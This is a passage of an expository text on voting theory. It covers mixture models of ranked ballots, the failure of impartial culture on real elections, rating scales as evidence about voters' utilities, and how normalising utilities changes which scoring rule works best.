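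The number of groups depends on the model. The same two researchers had earlier found only two groups in this poll using the rankings alone. One of those groups gave every candidate equal support, as impartial culture does, and collected the voters who did not fit the other. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) reports three groups for a mixture model that leaves out voters' characteristics.

*Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) fitted Plackett–Luce models to 15,449 ballots from an American Psychological Association election. On ballots that ranked only two candidates, a single model fitted badly, but a mixture of two passed both of the study's checks. The best model for the full set of ballots was a mixture of ten.

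A good fit doesn't prove that the groups exist. Zhao and Xia (2019) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that if voters rank only their top l candidates, the ballots can't always identify a mixture of k groups when l + 1 is at most 2k − 1. Two very different mixtures may then give every ballot the same probability. With two groups, this can happen when voters rank only their top two candidates, so the two groups in the psychologists' top-two ballots may not be the only ones that fit.

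A complete ranking of five candidates contains four choices, since last place is automatic. By the same theorem, such rankings can't always identify three or more groups. The four Irish groups therefore depend on information about age and satisfaction with the government as well as on the rankings.

### Real elections are not impartial

The Irish election is a simple test of impartial culture. With 1,269,836 valid votes and five candidates, impartial culture predicts about 253,967 first-place votes for each, with a standard deviation of about 450. McAleese got 574,424, more than 700 standard deviations above the prediction. No continuous distribution of i.i.d. utilities can explain this result.

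This is a problem for studies that use impartial culture to predict how often rules disagree, but not for Pivato's result about the best scores for a fixed profile.

Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes*, mapped real elections from a large part of the PrefLib database together with simulated ones, placing similar elections close together. One of their measures of similarity uses three features of an election: how much voters agree, how far they divide into two opposing camps, and how varied their ballots are. Most real elections were near simulated ones from spatial models, the Mallows model, or models in which voters tend to copy earlier ballots, but some didn't resemble any standard model.

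*Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) recommends using impartial culture only as a point of comparison, alongside real data and several other models.

### Ratings as a substitute for utilities

Ratings are the most direct evidence about the shape of utilities. The feeling thermometer in American election surveys asks people to rate politicians from 0 to 100, where 50 means neither warm nor cold. Germany's Politbarometer survey uses a scale from −5 to 5. Green-Armytage and colleagues treated these ratings as utilities and formed an election from every set of three politicians in each survey. The German data, from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, gave them 126,637 elections. They counted how often each rule elected the politician with the highest total rating:

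| Rule | Points for second place | Elected the highest-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0 | 90.3% |
| Intermediate | 0.2 | 92.9% |
| Intermediate | 0.3 | 94.1% |
| Borda | 0.5 | 95.4% |
| Intermediate | 0.7 | 93.8% |
| Antiplurality | 1 | 87.7% |

Borda, which has a middle score of 0.5, was the best of the eleven positional rules tested. Under i.i.d. utilities, the best middle score is also 0.5 if the distribution is symmetric, but only 0.2 for the Pareto with α = 2. The German ratings therefore look more like symmetric utilities than heavy-tailed ones. This is only indirect evidence, because the politicians weren't equally popular and the study counted correct winners instead of measuring expected welfare.

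Many people give two politicians the same rating, so the researchers had to decide how these people would rank them. They counted each tie as half a vote for each order. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002), in *On the model dependence of majority preference*, argue that researchers can't calculate even majority preferences from surveys or ballots without some model of how preferences lead to answers.

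### What a rating scale hides

A scale with a maximum can't show a heavy tail. Suppose voters report their utilities accurately up to 10, but give a rating of 10 to any candidate they value more than that. The Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and the exponential distribution, both with mean 3, then produce almost the same number of maximum ratings:

| Utilities | Ratings at the maximum | Average rating | Welfare missing from the ratings |
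|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 3 | 3.6% | 2.89 | 3.6% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 3.2% | 2.37 | 21% |

Under the Pareto distribution, a fifth of all welfare is above the top of the scale. The two distributions also differ at lower ratings, but inferring the tail from those requires assuming that voters use the scale evenly. Voters might instead reserve a 10 for the best candidate they can imagine and compress their other ratings to make room. The ratings would then not cluster at the maximum, even if the utilities had an extremely heavy tail.

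Simulations with heavy-tailed utilities therefore tend to assume the tail rather than estimate it. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) studies votes that distribute money to projects for work already done. It draws each voter's preferences from a Pareto distribution with α = 2.5, because voters have time to evaluate only a few projects and tend to follow each other. The authors chose this value to resemble real funding rounds, but they didn't estimate it from voters' utilities.

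There seems to be no published estimate of the tail index for voters' utilities in elections. Recent studies test other parts of the utility model. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) asks people to choose between pairs of public budgets, which can test, for example, whether people judge a budget by its total difference from their ideal budget. The study covers only one country and recommends testing such assumptions in each city before relying on them.

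*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) examines what a few comparisons per voter can reveal about the distribution of voters' preferences. It also considers asking voters whether each preference is strong or weak. It models each voter's preferences as a vector of weights on the candidates' features. Every vector has length 1, so no voter can care enormously more than others.

### Comparing one voter with another

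Adding up ratings assumes that a rating of 80 means the same for everyone. Suppose 45 voters rate A at 100 and B at 0, while 55 voters rate B at 70 and A at 30. A's total is 6,150 and B's is 3,850. A is the better candidate if the second group cares less about the result, but B is better if they care just as much and only avoid extreme ratings.

Green-Armytage and colleagues accept that they don't know whether the ratings they use are comparable between people. They reply that simulated utilities also depend on unverifiable assumptions, and have even less connection to real preferences. They also look for results that hold across several sources of data. The efficiencies of their 54 rules in the German and American surveys had a correlation of 0.95. The results are therefore less likely to depend on one survey's scale, but an error could still affect both surveys.

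Another reply is that random errors in comparing voters cancel out in large electorates, as Pivato showed. But if only B's supporters avoid extreme ratings in the example with 45 and 55 voters, the errors don't cancel, and surveying a million people would give the same wrong answer.

### What normalising changes

Another approach is to normalise the ratings by rescaling each voter's so that the last choice gets 0 and the first choice gets 1. In the example above, every voter then gives one candidate 1 and the other 0, so B wins by 55 to 45. This corrects for voters who avoid extreme ratings, but it also removes any real differences in how much voters care.

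In the German data, adding up normalised ratings elected the candidate with the highest original total 95.5% of the time, and Borda, which uses only the rankings, did so 95.4% of the time. So once these ratings were normalised, knowing exactly where each voter placed the middle candidate hardly helped. Most of the information that rankings lose was about how widely each voter's ratings were spread.

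The result also depends on how we normalise utilities. Suppose 45 voters like only A, while 55 like B and C equally and dislike A. If each voter's utilities run from 0 to 1, B and C get 55 each and A gets 45. If each voter's utilities must add up to 1, the 55 voters can give B and C only 0.5 each, so A wins with 45 against 27.5 each for B and C.

Normalising also reduces the effect of a heavy tail, because a voter with one enormous utility can't count for more than anyone else. The best score for second place is then the average normalised utility of a second choice. New calculations for three candidates with i.i.d. utilities give:

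| Utilities | Best middle score, original utilities | Best middle score, utilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

In the 45-30-25 election with Pareto utilities, A is the best candidate when α is 2 or 1.5, because the middle score is below 0.214. Normalising the utilities makes B best for every α above 1, because the expected total gain to the 45 voters who rank A first from electing A instead of B no longer exceeds the expected total loss to the other 55.
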